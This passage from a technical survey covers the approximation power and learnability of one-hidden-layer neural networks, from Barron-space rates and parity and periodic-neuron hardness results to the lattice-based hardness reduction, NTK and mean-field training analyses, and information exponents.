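Mao and Xu show that single-hidden-layer networks come within a logarithmic factor of this limit, because their parameters don't need much precision. For a ReLU network with a million parameters and 100 inputs, Mao and Xu's formula gives about 30 bits per parameter, plus a constant.

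For targets with r derivatives, certain narrow, very deep ReLU networks with P parameters reach a squared error of order P^(−4r/d), whereas polynomials with P coefficients reach only P^(−2r/d). But Mao and Xu can prove only that about P² bits per parameter are enough for the deep networks, or P³ bits in total. In terms of total bits B, the networks' guarantee is then B^(−4r/(3d)), which is worse than the polynomials' B^(−2r/d), ignoring logarithmic factors. Mao and Xu acknowledge that the P² estimate may be too pessimistic, but the metric entropy of the class still limits how small the error can be for a given number of bits.

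### Do networks have an advantage?

Mao and Xu conclude that, measured in bits, no method achieves a fundamentally better order than classical methods. They attribute the dimension-free rate of networks to the smallness of the target class, not to a special power of the architecture. They compare the functions with norm at most 1 in the Barron space for ReLU units with the functions that have (d + 3)/2 derivatives whose squares have a bounded average. For 100 inputs, that means 51.5 derivatives (fractional derivatives have a standard definition). The two classes have metric entropies of the same order, and polynomials with fixed terms approximate the second class at the same rate that networks approximate the first.

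This part of the argument is sound. It restates, in terms of bits, the older objection that Barron's rate is what one would expect for target functions with about d/2 derivatives.

But the comparison changes the targets along with the method. To see what the network itself contributes, one has to give both methods the same class, as the n-width does. Siegel and Xu show that on Barron space for ReLU units, the squared error of the best fixed basis falls only as n^(−3/d). The exponents for 100 inputs are:

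| Method | Targets | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Network that chooses its units | Barron space | 1.03 |
| Fixed basis | 51.5 derivatives | 1.03 |
| Fixed basis | Barron space | 0.03 |

On Barron space, the network needs about twice as many units to halve the squared error, while the fixed basis needs about 11 billion times as many functions. The exponent for the fixed basis is still no better than 0.03 when we count bits instead of functions, because m bits allow at most m coefficients if each coefficient takes at least one bit.

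Two classes of functions with equal metric entropy need descriptions of equal length, but a kind of description that suits one may not suit the other. A single ReLU unit belongs to Barron space, though its second derivative is not square-integrable. Its corner can run in any direction, and a list of terms fixed in advance cannot cover enough directions when d is large. Barron space is small enough to make a rate near 1/n possible, but only a method that chooses its terms to suit the target can reach that rate. Networks can choose their terms this way, and so can Jones's sums of waves.

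## 2017 to 2026: functions with a small Barron constant that are hard to learn

A learner has to work out from the examples which units suit the target. For some targets with a small Barron constant, no fast algorithm seems able to do this, even though a network of moderate size fits the target and a modest number of examples identifies it. Two such targets are the parity of a hidden set of bits and a cosine in an unknown direction, each of which is a single wave.

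### The parity of a hidden set of bits

Let the input be d random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let S be a hidden set of k positions. The target is 1 if the bits in S include an even number of 1s, and −1 if they include an odd number. As a formula,

f(x) = cos(π Σᵢ xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the positions i in S. This is one wave, whose frequency vector has the entry π at each position in S and 0 elsewhere. Measured by the sum of the absolute values of the entries, as for other targets on a cube, the Barron constant is πk, and the bound on the squared error is (2πk)²/n. For 10 hidden positions, about 395,000 units guarantee an error of at most 0.01. The bound is very loose here, since 10 step units compute the function exactly by flipping the output each time the number of 1s in S goes up by one.

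A few dozen examples are enough to identify S. Two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so each noise-free example rules out a given wrong set with probability ½. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 positions out of 100, and after 54 examples the chance that any wrong set still fits all of them is below one in a thousand.

A fast algorithm can even find S from examples. Suppose the inputs have three bits, and the number of 1s at the positions in S is odd for 110, odd for 011 and even for 111. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i is in S and 0 otherwise. Then s₁ + s₂ is odd and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even, so s₃ is 1. Since s₂ + s₃ is odd, s₂ is 0, and so s₁ is 1. This is Gaussian elimination, except that only odd and even matter. With 100 bits, 110 examples almost always determine S, and the calculation takes about a million operations.

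Elimination works by adding equations together, which also adds their errors. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the sum of 20 labels is right only 50.6% of the time. Cryptographers use the noisy version as a standard example of a hard problem.

### Learning from averages

Gradient descent averages the gradient of the loss over many examples and moves the weights accordingly, rather than solving equations. Michael Kearns's statistical query model describes algorithms of this kind. The learner chooses a function h(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives its average over the whole distribution, with an error of at most τ, the tolerance, but never sees individual examples. Since an average over N examples is typically off by about 1/√N, a tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to about a million examples.

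Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, show how training with squared error fits this model. For a network g, the average gradient of (g(x) − y)² is

2 E[g(x) ∇g(x)] − 2 E[y ∇g(x)],

where ∇ takes derivatives with respect to the weights. The first term does not involve the labels. The second is a list of averages of y times some function of x, which theorists call correlational queries.

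Such queries reveal almost nothing about a parity. The product of two different parities averages to zero over random bits, so parities are orthonormal, like the waves in Barron's lower bound for fixed basis functions. If a function q has an average square of at most 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ with q. For every other parity, 0 is an acceptable answer to the query. Each answer of 0 therefore eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates, and a learner that keeps receiving 0 may need about τ²N queries if there are N candidates. The argument covers all statistical queries, because with labels of 1 and −1 any h(x, y) is a function of x alone plus y times another function of x.

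For 100 bits, the three requirements are very different:

| Positions in S | Units for an error of 0.01, by Barron's bound | Noise-free examples | Queries with tolerance 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99,000 | 37 | 75 |
| 10 | 395,000 | 54 | 17 million |
| 20 | 1.6 million | 79 | 540 trillion |

For a fixed k, the number of candidates grows as d^k, which is polynomial in d. If k grows with d, no fixed power of d bounds this number.

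### Parity experiments in 2017

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, tested this on real networks. They chose S at random, including each position with probability 1/2, and trained a single hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, enough to represent every parity exactly. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d increased. At around d = 30, the network did no better than chance after any reasonable training time.

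They explained the failure by measuring how much the gradient depends on the target. Averaged over all 2^d parities, the variance of the gradient at any setting of the weights is at most G²/2^d, where G² bounds the mean squared length of ∇g(x). With d = 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on S typically has size G/33,000 or less. Sampling noise hides a signal this small unless each gradient is averaged over about a billion examples. The bound holds for every architecture, so a wider or deeper network would not help.

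Another experiment shows that more detailed labels can supply the missing information. Each input was a set of small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and the target was the parity of the slopes. With only the parity as a label, training slowed as the number of images grew, until it made no progress. Training was much faster when the network also received a label for each line.

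*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) argues that a small variance does not prove that gradient methods must fail, since the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Stochastic gradient descent computes gradients on a few examples at a time, so it is not strictly a statistical query algorithm. The same paper proves that stochastic gradient descent can imitate any polynomial-time learner, given a suitably designed network. Goel and colleagues conclude that an unconditional lower bound for stochastic gradient descent would prove P ≠ NP. The statistical query bounds apply when training uses only averages, as the experiments suggest it does on ordinary networks.

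### Ordinary networks with Gaussian inputs

Random bits are unlike most real data, but learning can also be hard when the target and the input distribution are smooth, as *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Song, Vempala and colleagues, 2017) shows. The target is a wave-shaped function of the sum of a hidden subset of the d inputs, built from roughly s√d sigmoids of steepness s. The inputs can be Gaussian or uniform on an interval, among other choices. A statistical query learner needs a number of queries exponential in d to do even slightly better than a constant. In experiments, stochastic gradient descent stopped beating the constant once s√d passed a threshold. The theorem covers only queries answered with averages no more accurate than those over about s²d examples, so it does not rule out successful training with much larger batches.

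Two groups removed that restriction in 2020 for correlational queries, Gaussian inputs and noise-free labels. Goel and colleagues proved that learning networks with m ReLU or sigmoid units can take d^(c log m) queries, for some constant c > 0, even if the tolerance is any fixed inverse power of d and m grows with d. Their networks depend on a hidden set of k inputs and have 2^k units, one for each pattern of plus and minus signs on those inputs. Each unit's output weight is the product of the signs in its pattern, which is a parity. Networks with different hidden sets are then exactly uncorrelated, even though the inputs are Gaussian instead of bits and the units are ordinary ReLUs or sigmoids.

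Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved a stronger bound in terms of the number of units. For k ReLU units, a learner needs either a tolerance of d^(−ck) or exponentially many queries. They also showed that the signs of the output weights make a large difference. If all are positive, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for up to about √(log d) units. It estimates the matrix

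E[f(x)(xxᵀ − I)],

which is positive along the directions that affect the target and zero along directions perpendicular to them, so its leading eigenvectors recover the directions that matter most. Units with opposite signs can cancel in this matrix. The hard networks are arranged so that they cancel not only here but in every average of the target times a polynomial of low degree.

These lower bounds do not rule out other fast algorithms, including some forms of gradient descent. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) analyzes training that uses the same example twice. If the weights start at zero, the first step moves the weight vector to a multiple of yx. The gradient in the second step contains yφ′(w · x), which is a nonlinear function of the label because w now depends on y. This in effect gives the learner averages involving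 y² and higher powers, which no single correlational query provides. Showing that a target is hard for every fast algorithm requires a different kind of proof.

### A cosine in an unknown direction

Let the inputs be d independent standard normal variables, and let the target be

f(x) = cos(2πγ w · x)/(2π), with γ = 2√d,

where w is an unknown vector of length 1. Theorists call this a periodic neuron. Its only frequency has length 2πγ and its amplitude is 1/(2π), so C_f = γ = 2√d. On a ball of radius √d, Barron's bound is

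(2 × √d × 2√d)²/n = 16d²/n.

About half of all Gaussian inputs fall outside that ball, because their squared length averages d. Doubling the radius to 2√d raises the bound to 64d²/n and leaves only about e^(−0.8d) of the inputs outside, or one in 10³⁵ when d = 100. The network's outputs grow no faster than a fixed power of d, so these inputs add practically nothing to the squared error. The number of units needed for a given accuracy is therefore polynomial in d.

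With 100 inputs, C_f is 20, and always predicting zero gives a squared error of 0.0127. Barron's bound on the larger ball guarantees a tenth of that error with about 500 million units. As with parity, far fewer units are enough. A staircase in the direction w with about 2,000 steps, ten for each period of the wave, reduces the error to about 3% of that from predicting zero.

The hard part is finding w. The table shows how strongly the target correlates with a cosine of the same frequency whose direction is slightly wrong, again for 100 inputs:

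| Angle between the guess and w | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.55 |
| 1° | 0.09 |
| 2° | 0.00007 |
| 5° | 8 × 10⁻²⁷ |

A guess that is five degrees off has no lower error than one that is ninety degrees off, so the error surface slopes toward the answer only very close to it. A random direction falls within one degree of w or −w with probability below 10⁻¹⁷⁴. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues report a theorem of Shamir that makes this precise for periodic functions of one weighted sum. For any network, the variance of the gradient is exponentially small in d and in the frequency.

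A polynomial number of examples is enough to learn these functions if computing time is ignored. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) analyzes a search that lists closely spaced directions, counts how many examples are consistent with each, and returns the direction with the highest count. If the cosine is scaled to run from −1 to 1 and the labels are off by at most 0.0001, the paper's theorem guarantees success for 100 inputs with about 54,000 examples, but the list has about 10³⁶⁵ directions. For Gaussian noise, Barron's 1994 argument about choosing from a finite list also gives a polynomial number of examples.

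Without noise, a much faster method exists. The arccosine of each label, divided by 2π, gives a number zᵢ between 0 and ½ for which

γ w · xᵢ = εᵢzᵢ + Kᵢ,

where the sign εᵢ and the whole number Kᵢ are unknown. Any d + 1 input vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the learner can calculate numbers λᵢ, not all zero, for which Σλᵢxᵢ = 0. Multiplying the equations by λᵢ and adding them removes w:

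Σ λᵢ(εᵢzᵢ + Kᵢ) = 0.

The only unknowns left are whole numbers. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm finds them in polynomial time, and solving a system of linear equations then gives w. For 100 inputs, this method needs only 101 examples. It succeeds where gradient methods fail because, like elimination for parities, it uses the exact values of individual labels. It is also just as sensitive to label errors as elimination. For 100 inputs, the theorem guarantees success only if the labels are correct to about 42 million decimal places.

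### From a learner to short lattice vectors

GapSVP is the decision version of the shortest vector problem. Its input is a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) and a length t. The task is to decide whether the shortest nonzero vector is shorter than t or at least αt long, given that one of the two is true. The LLL algorithm solves this in polynomial time when α is exponential in the dimension. Cryptographers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm, classical or quantum, solves it for every lattice when α is only a fixed power of the dimension.

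Li and colleagues connect this problem to learning single-hidden-layer networks. The inputs are standard normal, and the labels carry Gaussian noise whose size can be any inverse power of d, such as 1/d or 1/d¹⁰. The learner succeeds if its squared error is below that of the best constant predictor by at least some inverse power of d. It may return any predictor that is quick to compute, not just a network. If a polynomial-time learner can do this for all ReLU networks of some width that grows faster than √(d log d), then a polynomial-time quantum algorithm solves GapSVP to within a polynomial factor.

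The proof turns the learner into a detector of hidden structure:

1. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang had shown in 2021 that GapSVP reduces to a problem called continuous learning with errors. Each example is a Gaussian vector x with a number z between −½ and ½. Either every z is γ w · x plus a little noise, with whole numbers subtracted to bring it into that range, or z is purely random and unrelated to x. The task is to decide which. For γ ≥ 2√d and noise of inverse-polynomial size, a fast way to decide would solve GapSVP on a quantum computer.
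2. Apply a function φ with period 1 to each z. Subtracting whole numbers does not change φ, so in the structured case the result is φ(γ w · x) plus a small error. If the slope of φ never exceeds 1, this error is no larger than the noise in z.
3. The error depends on x in a complicated way, so add fresh Gaussian noise that is much larger. With a million examples, the proof makes the added noise at least 100 million times the original. The whole dataset is then so close to one with purely Gaussian noise that the probability of any outcome differs by at most 0.4 percentage points.
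4. Run the learner, and test its predictor on new examples. In the structured case, it beats the best constant often enough to be useful. In the random case, no predictor can, because x contains no information about the label. Comparing the two errors answers the question in step 1.

To obtain ReLU networks, Li and colleagues take φ to be a triangle wave. A network with 4R + 2 units equals this wave exactly between −R and R, and Gaussian inputs practically never take γ w · x outside that range if R is large enough. With 100 inputs, 402 units cover all w · x between −5 and 5. Because a triangle wave has corners, its Barron constant is infinite. But this network's total output weight is about 16,000 when the weight vectors are scaled to length 1, and the total grows only as a fixed power of d. A moderate variation norm therefore does not make a target easy to learn either.

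The first half of the proof works for any φ with period 1, slope at most 1 and values between −1 and 1. The cosine divided by 2π is one such function, so the theorem applies to the target with C_f = 2√d. Restricting the inputs to the ball of radius 2√d changes the data by an exponentially small amount, so the problem is just as hard on a bounded domain. If the lattice assumption is correct, there is no polynomial-time algorithm for Barron's class, at least with noisy labels, which answers the question he raised in 1993.

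The earlier query bounds are unconditional but apply only to learners that use certain kinds of averages, while the lattice argument covers every polynomial-time algorithm but relies on an unproved assumption. Klivans and Sherstov had already used lattices to prove that some networks are hard to learn, but with specially constructed distributions on bits. Song, Zadik and Bruna moved to Gaussian inputs, but their proof stops at step 2, where the noise in the labels can depend on the input, so the difficulty could come from that dependence. Li and colleagues remove this possibility by using independent Gaussian noise, which is the usual assumption in regression and which many successful algorithms tolerate in small amounts.

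### Limits of the hardness theorem

The theorem is about learners that must succeed on every network of the given width. The hard networks are unusual in that all their units have parallel weight vectors and differ only in their biases and output weights. The direction w is random, so these networks are hard to learn for typical directions. But the theorem does not show that a network with independently chosen random weights is hard to learn. Many of the algorithms that provably learn single-hidden-layer networks require linearly independent weight vectors, so they don't cover the hard networks, whose weight vectors all lie on one line.

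If the lattice assumption is right, the theorem implies that the computation any method needs must eventually outgrow every fixed power of d. It does not prove that the example with 100 inputs is out of reach, because computers can already find the shortest vectors in many lattices of 100 dimensions.

Hardness theorems for deeper networks don't require noise, but for networks with one hidden layer, the case of exponentially small noise remains open. Li and colleagues extend their argument to noise as small as 2^(−d^η) for any η below ½. At that noise level, a fast learner would improve on the exponential approximation factor that the LLL method has guaranteed since 1982. For still smaller noise, some brittle algorithm might learn all polynomial-width networks with one hidden layer, as LLL does for a single cosine.

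### The lattice assumption in late 2026

Researchers have twice announced quantum algorithms that would have overturned the assumption. In *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, Chen (2024) claimed to solve GapSVP in polynomial time for polynomial approximation factors, but the algorithm had an error that Chen could not fix. In August 2026 Daniel Simon claimed another polynomial-time algorithm. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry soon proved that the algorithm as published cannot work under any analysis.

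The year's AI-assisted findings are correct, but they concern different problems from the one Li and colleagues use. In July, Anthropic released an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to recognize when two lattices of a special kind are the same up to a change of coordinates.

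On November 30, the company published four papers on lattices, with computer-checked proofs by an internal version of its Claude model. One gives a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, whose algebraic symmetry makes cryptography more efficient. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning the exponent grows only as a power of the logarithm of the dimension. This is a large theoretical advance on a family of lattices that underlies current encryption standards. In practice, attacking even the weakest versions of those standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

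The hardness theorem for networks assumes that GapSVP is hard for lattices in general, so a fast algorithm for a symmetric family such as module lattices does not contradict that assumption. A panel of cryptographers who saw the papers in advance makes the same distinction in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They report no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices and say that other results in the collection strengthen the theoretical case for the security of unstructured lattices.

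Anthropic and OpenAI have also found cryptographic weaknesses that they are keeping secret. According to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), the companies said on December 5 that these weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards. The main standards rely on lattices, so the secret findings are unlikely to include a practical algorithm for GapSVP, though outsiders cannot check this.

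The assumption therefore still stands. Decades of attempts to break it with classical computers have failed, but *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) points out that researchers have studied quantum attacks much less. A polynomial-time quantum algorithm for GapSVP would remove this reason for believing that the periodic neuron is hard to learn, but it would not by itself give a fast learning algorithm for classical computers.

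## 2018 to 2026: what gradient descent and posterior sampling are proved to achieve

If the lattice assumption holds, no polynomial-time algorithm learns every network with one hidden layer. A theorem about a practical training method therefore has to restrict the targets or leave something unproved, such as a bound on the running time. Most such theorems since 2018 are about very wide networks, where gradient descent behaves more simply.

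How it behaves depends on the scaling of the output. Write the network as

g(x) = s Σₖ cₖ φ(aₖ · x + bₖ)

and start every parameter at a random value of moderate size. The network can compute the same functions with s = 1/√n as with s = 1/n, because the output weights can make up the difference, but training goes differently. Suppose there are 10,000 units and the output at some input has to change by about 1. With s = 1/√n = 0.01, each unit only has to change by 0.01 in the right direction, since 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. With s = 1/n = 0.0001, each unit has to change by about 1, which is as large as its random starting value.

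### Barely moving weights and the neural tangent kernel

With the 1/√n scaling, the hidden weights of a very wide network stay close to where they started, and the output depends almost linearly on the small changes in the parameters. Theorists usually study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. On half the mean squared training error, gradient flow changes the output at x at the rate

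−(1/N) Σᵢ K(x, Xᵢ) (g(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ).

Here K(x, x′) is the sum, over all parameters, of the output's derivative at x times its derivative at x′, each taken with respect to that parameter. K therefore measures how much a step that raises the output at x′ also raises it at x. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced this function in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). According to *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), they proved that, over any training period of bounded length, K converges to a fixed kernel as the layers widen.

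Once K is fixed, the equation is linear. The component of the N training errors along each eigenvector of the matrix with entries K(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) shrinks as exp(−λt/N), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue and t is the training time. If the smallest eigenvalue is positive, the training error falls exponentially to zero. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) points out that fixing K replaces a highly nonconvex problem with a convex one. This guarantees a small optimization error for an ordinary algorithm, but it does not imply that the network predicts well, because the training error falls exponentially even when the labels are random numbers.

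It can also require many more examples. If the output starts at zero, the learned function is always a combination of the N functions K(x, X₁), …, K(x, X_N), none of which depends on the labels. McDonald and Barron describe this as linear regression on a prefixed set of basis functions. The 1993 lower bound for fixed basis functions therefore applies, with the number of examples N in place of the number of units. It applies even though the training inputs are random, because the lemma behind it concerns the average error over 2N waves, so the error for at least one wave is still large when averaged over the draw of the inputs. With 20 input variables, halving this bound takes 1,024 times as many examples, however wide the network is, whereas four times as many roughly halves Barron's 1994 guarantee for the best-fitting network.

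### Random features and a single ReLU

A simpler method freezes the hidden weights at their random starting values and trains only the output weights. The frozen units are called random features. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, show that many convergence proofs for wide networks amount to analyses of this method. If hardly any ReLU units switch on or off at a training input during training, one can treat the on–off pattern as fixed, which makes the network linear in the weights. Such proofs can only cover targets that random features can learn.

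Fixed random features do worse than trained ones even on a linear target. Let f(x) = w · x, where x has d coordinates and w has length 1. Gradient descent on a single linear unit finds w. Suppose instead that the features are aₖ · x for n random directions aₖ, with n < d. Their linear combinations have weight vectors in a random n-dimensional subspace, which contains on average a fraction n/d of the squared length of w. With 100 inputs and 50 features, that is half. Yehudai and Shamir prove that for n = d/2 the squared error is at least ¼, except with a probability exponentially small in d.

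Their main theorem concerns a single ReLU unit with Gaussian inputs. If its weight vector has length d³ and its bias takes a suitable value, random features can reach a squared error of 1/50 only if the number of features times the largest output weight is exponential in d. The proof adds up ReLUs in one direction with alternating signs to make a triangle wave. If random features could approximate every ReLU with moderate output weights, they could also approximate this wave. They cannot, because a fast wave in a random direction is almost uncorrelated with any function chosen in advance. Gradient methods fail to learn the periodic neuron for the same reason.

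The required accuracy is much stricter than 1/50 suggests. Dividing the target by d³ gives a unit with a weight vector of length 1, but the squared error becomes 1/(50d⁶), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for 100 inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that random features fail at an accuracy needed in practice. However, *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* reports a difference in an experiment with 1,500 units, 10,000 examples and a single ReLU as the target. The error fell roughly as 1/t² in every dimension tested when all the weights were trainable, but much more slowly in high dimension when the hidden weights were frozen.

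Random features do well on polynomials of low degree. Vempala and Wilmes prove that, with d^(O(k)) random units and examples, gradient descent on the output weights alone comes close to the best polynomial of degree k for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The exponent has to grow with k because polynomials of higher degree have many more coefficients. A general polynomial in 100 inputs has 5,151 at degree 2 and 96,560,646 at degree 5. They also prove that statistical query algorithms need about d^(O(k)) queries for certain families of polynomials, even though about k log d examples would be enough to identify the target. A bound that is polynomial in d can still be very large. Yehudai and Shamir give a short proof of a similar result, but their explicit formula requires more than 10¹⁵⁰ units for quadratics in 100 inputs, at an accuracy of 0.1 and with the other constants set to one.

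### Units as moving particles

With the 1/n scaling, the output is an average over units, and the hidden weights move far during training. Each unit can be treated as a particle whose position is given by its parameters. With infinitely many units, the network becomes a distribution of particles, and the training error is a convex function of that distribution, as in the convex problem of 2005. Physicists call this kind of limit a mean-field limit.

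Convexity alone doesn't prevent training from getting stuck, because gradient descent can only move existing units. Let the target be ReLU(x), with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let the units be c ReLU(ax) without biases. Suppose every unit starts with a negative a. Each unit is then zero for positive x, so examples with positive x contribute nothing to its gradient. Training makes the output zero for negative x and stops with a squared error of 1/6, even though adding a unit with positive a would reduce the error. If even one unit starts with small, equal, positive values of a and c, both grow as e^(t/6) until the network begins to fit the target.

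Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, turned this observation into a theorem. A distribution of particles is optimal when no unit anywhere, present or absent, could reduce the loss. Gradient flow can stop under a weaker condition, namely that the force on each existing particle is zero. Two assumptions close the gap:

- The output of a unit scales with its parameters, or at least with its output weight, so that a useful unit grows. ReLU and sigmoid units both have this property.
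- The particles initially surround the origin, so that some of them point in every direction. The flow then preserves this property.

Near any distribution that is not optimal, some particles already point in a direction that lowers the loss, and their growth moves the network away from that distribution. So if the flow converges, it converges to a global optimum.

The theorem assumes that the flow converges, and it gives no rate. It also requires infinitely many units, since no finite set of particles surrounds the origin, and for ReLU units it requires a change of parameters to smooth out a jump in the derivative. It therefore doesn't contradict the hardness of the periodic neuron, where training might take exponential time or exponentially many units. In Chizat and Bach's experiments, when a ReLU network with 4 units generated the data, training failed with 5 units but succeeded with 10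 and with 100. On their synthetic problems, training succeeded with slightly more units than the target had, whereas fixing the particles on a grid and fitting the output weights requires exponentially many.

Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna (2026) write in *A Functional-Space Mean-Field Theory of Partially-Trained Three-Layer Neural Networks* that no convergence rate is known in general for mean-field networks with one hidden layer. The existing rates rely on strong assumptions, a special task or a modified algorithm. One modification adds random noise to the gradient and includes a penalty that keeps the particles spread out. The loss then converges exponentially if the penalty is strong enough, but the rate can shrink exponentially as the dimension grows. Chen and colleagues obtain an exponential rate for the training error under plain gradient flow by putting a layer of frozen random units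 in front of the trained ones, so their network has more than one hidden layer.

### How slowly the error can fall

For some targets, a fast rate is impossible. In *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, Wojtowytsch and E prove that there is a target on the unit cube, with values and slope at most 1, for which mean-field training cannot reduce the squared error faster than

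t^(−4/(d−2)).

More exactly, for any larger exponent γ, the error exceeds t^(−γ) at arbitrarily late times. This holds for any number of units, even infinitely many, and for any number of training examples. With 102 inputs, the exponent is 0.04, so halving the error takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) times as long.

The proof combines a speed limit with an approximation bound:

1. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the average squared speed of the particles. The total fall cannot exceed the initial loss, so the particles' root-mean-square displacement by time t is at most √t times a constant.
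2. The average squared size of the parameters therefore grows no faster than t. The variation norm V of the network is at most a constant times this average, so it grows no faster than t either.
3. For some function with slope at most 1, networks with norm at most V cannot achieve a squared error that falls faster than V^(−4/(d−2)). Replacing V with t gives the theorem.

The third step also shows that the hard target must lie outside Barron space, because the limit does not apply to targets with a finite variation norm. The theorem therefore gives no lower bound for targets inside the space.

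Wojtowytsch and E trained networks of 1,500 ReLU units on 20,000 examples, using one target inside Barron space and one outside it. The first target was the difference between the distances from x to two points, and the error fell about as t^(−1.5) or faster in every dimension. The second was built from the maximum of the inputs, and the error fell more slowly as the dimension grew. When they cut the data to 4,000 examples in 250 dimensions, the training error for the second target fell quickly while the error on new inputs rose.

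The experiment doesn't show that every target in Barron space is easy to learn. Distance functions are averages of units spread evenly over all directions, which suits a random start. The periodic neuron is also in the space, but its units must all line up with one hidden direction. Wojtowytsch and E conclude only that a proof of fast convergence must assume that an optimal network exists in the space, and the hardness results imply that this assumption is not enough.

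Na and Yang's *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, posted in February 2025 and revised in March 2026, extends the bound to smoother targets. For any r below d/2, some target with r continuous derivatives keeps the error from falling faster than t^(−4r/(d−2r)). For 102 inputs this gives:

| Derivatives | Exponent | Training time needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 34 million times as long |
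| 2 | 0.08 | 4,900 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 24 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 4.1 |
| 25 | 1.92 | 1.4 |

As Na and Yang emphasize, the curse of dimensionality persists for any fixed r, since the training time grows exponentially with d. But in the table, the bound weakens quickly as r increases, and with ten derivatives it is already mild for 102 inputs. The hard targets again lie outside Barron space, and Na and Yang also prove that having r derivatives does not guarantee membership when r is below d/2. For activation functions that grow faster than the ReLU, with slope growing like |x|^δ, the numerator 4r becomes (4 + 2δ)r for networks of finite width, so squared ReLUs might train somewhat faster but would still face the curse of dimensionality.

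### Targets that depend on one direction

Much stronger guarantees are possible for targets of the form f(x) = g(w · x), where w is an unknown vector of length 1 and the inputs are independent standard normal variables. Such a target has the same Barron constant as g, however many inputs there are. Most of the difficulty in learning it is finding w. In 2021 Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath showed how the number of examples needed to find w depends on g.

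They write g as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, of which the first few after the constant are

z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z.

The product of two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero when z is standard normal. The information exponent of g, written s here, is the lowest degree above zero whose Hermite polynomial has a nonzero weight in the sum. For example, z³ = (z³ − 3z) + 3z contains the polynomial of degree 1, so its information exponent is 1. The function z³ − 3z is the Hermite polynomial of degree 3, so its information exponent is 3.

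Let u be the current weight vector of a unit, with length 1, and let m = w · u be its overlap with the right direction, w. Hermite polynomials of degree k in w · x and u · x have correlation mᵏ, and those of different degrees have correlation 0. At a random start, m is about 1/√d, or 0.1 for 100 inputs. If the activation function has the same form as the target, the initial correlation between unit and target is (9m + 6m³)/15 ≈ 0.06 for z³ and m³ = 0.001 for z³ − 3z, which is about sixty times smaller.

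A rough calculation gives the number of examples. Suppose stochastic gradient descent uses each example once, with step size η.

1. On average, a step increases the overlap by about ηm^(s−1), the slope of mˢ up to a constant.
2. The rest of the step is noise spread over d directions. It adds about η²d to the squared length of u, and rescaling u to length 1 then reduces the overlap by about η²dm.
3. The gain exceeds this loss only if η is below about m^(s−2)/d. With η near that limit, each example increases the overlap by about m^(2s−3)/d.
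4. Doubling the overlap therefore takes about d × m^(4−2s) examples. At m = 1/√d, that is d^(s−1).

For s of 3 or more, the first doubling takes the most examples, so the total is of order d^(s−1). For s = 2, every doubling takes about d examples, which gives a total of order d log d, and for s = 1 the total is about d. With 100 inputs and constants set to one, an exponent of 3 requires 10,000 examples and an exponent of 5 requires 100 million. A fixed basis needs 176,851 functions to represent every cubic in 100 inputs, including the easy target z³.

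The rule assumes that g stays the same as d grows, and a small information exponent helps only if the corresponding weight is not tiny. The periodic neuron has an information exponent of 2, because a cosine is even, but for 100 inputs its weight on z² − 1 is around 10⁻³⁴²⁵. There is practically no signal to follow, although the rule would suggest that the neuron is easy to learn.

### Using the labels better

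An information exponent above 1 is also less of an obstacle than it looks, because it describes learners that average the labels themselves times functions of x. Take y = z³ − 3z with z = w · x. The average of yx is zero, since the target has no component of degree 1, but the average of y³x is

E[z(z³ − 3z)³] w = (945 − 945 + 405 − 81) w = 324 w.

Cubing the labels immediately gives a crude estimate of the direction. Rare large labels dominate the cubes, so it takes about 110 examples per input before the signal matches the noise. For 100 inputs, that is no better than the 10,000 examples above, but for 10,000 inputs it is about 1.1 million examples instead of 100 million.

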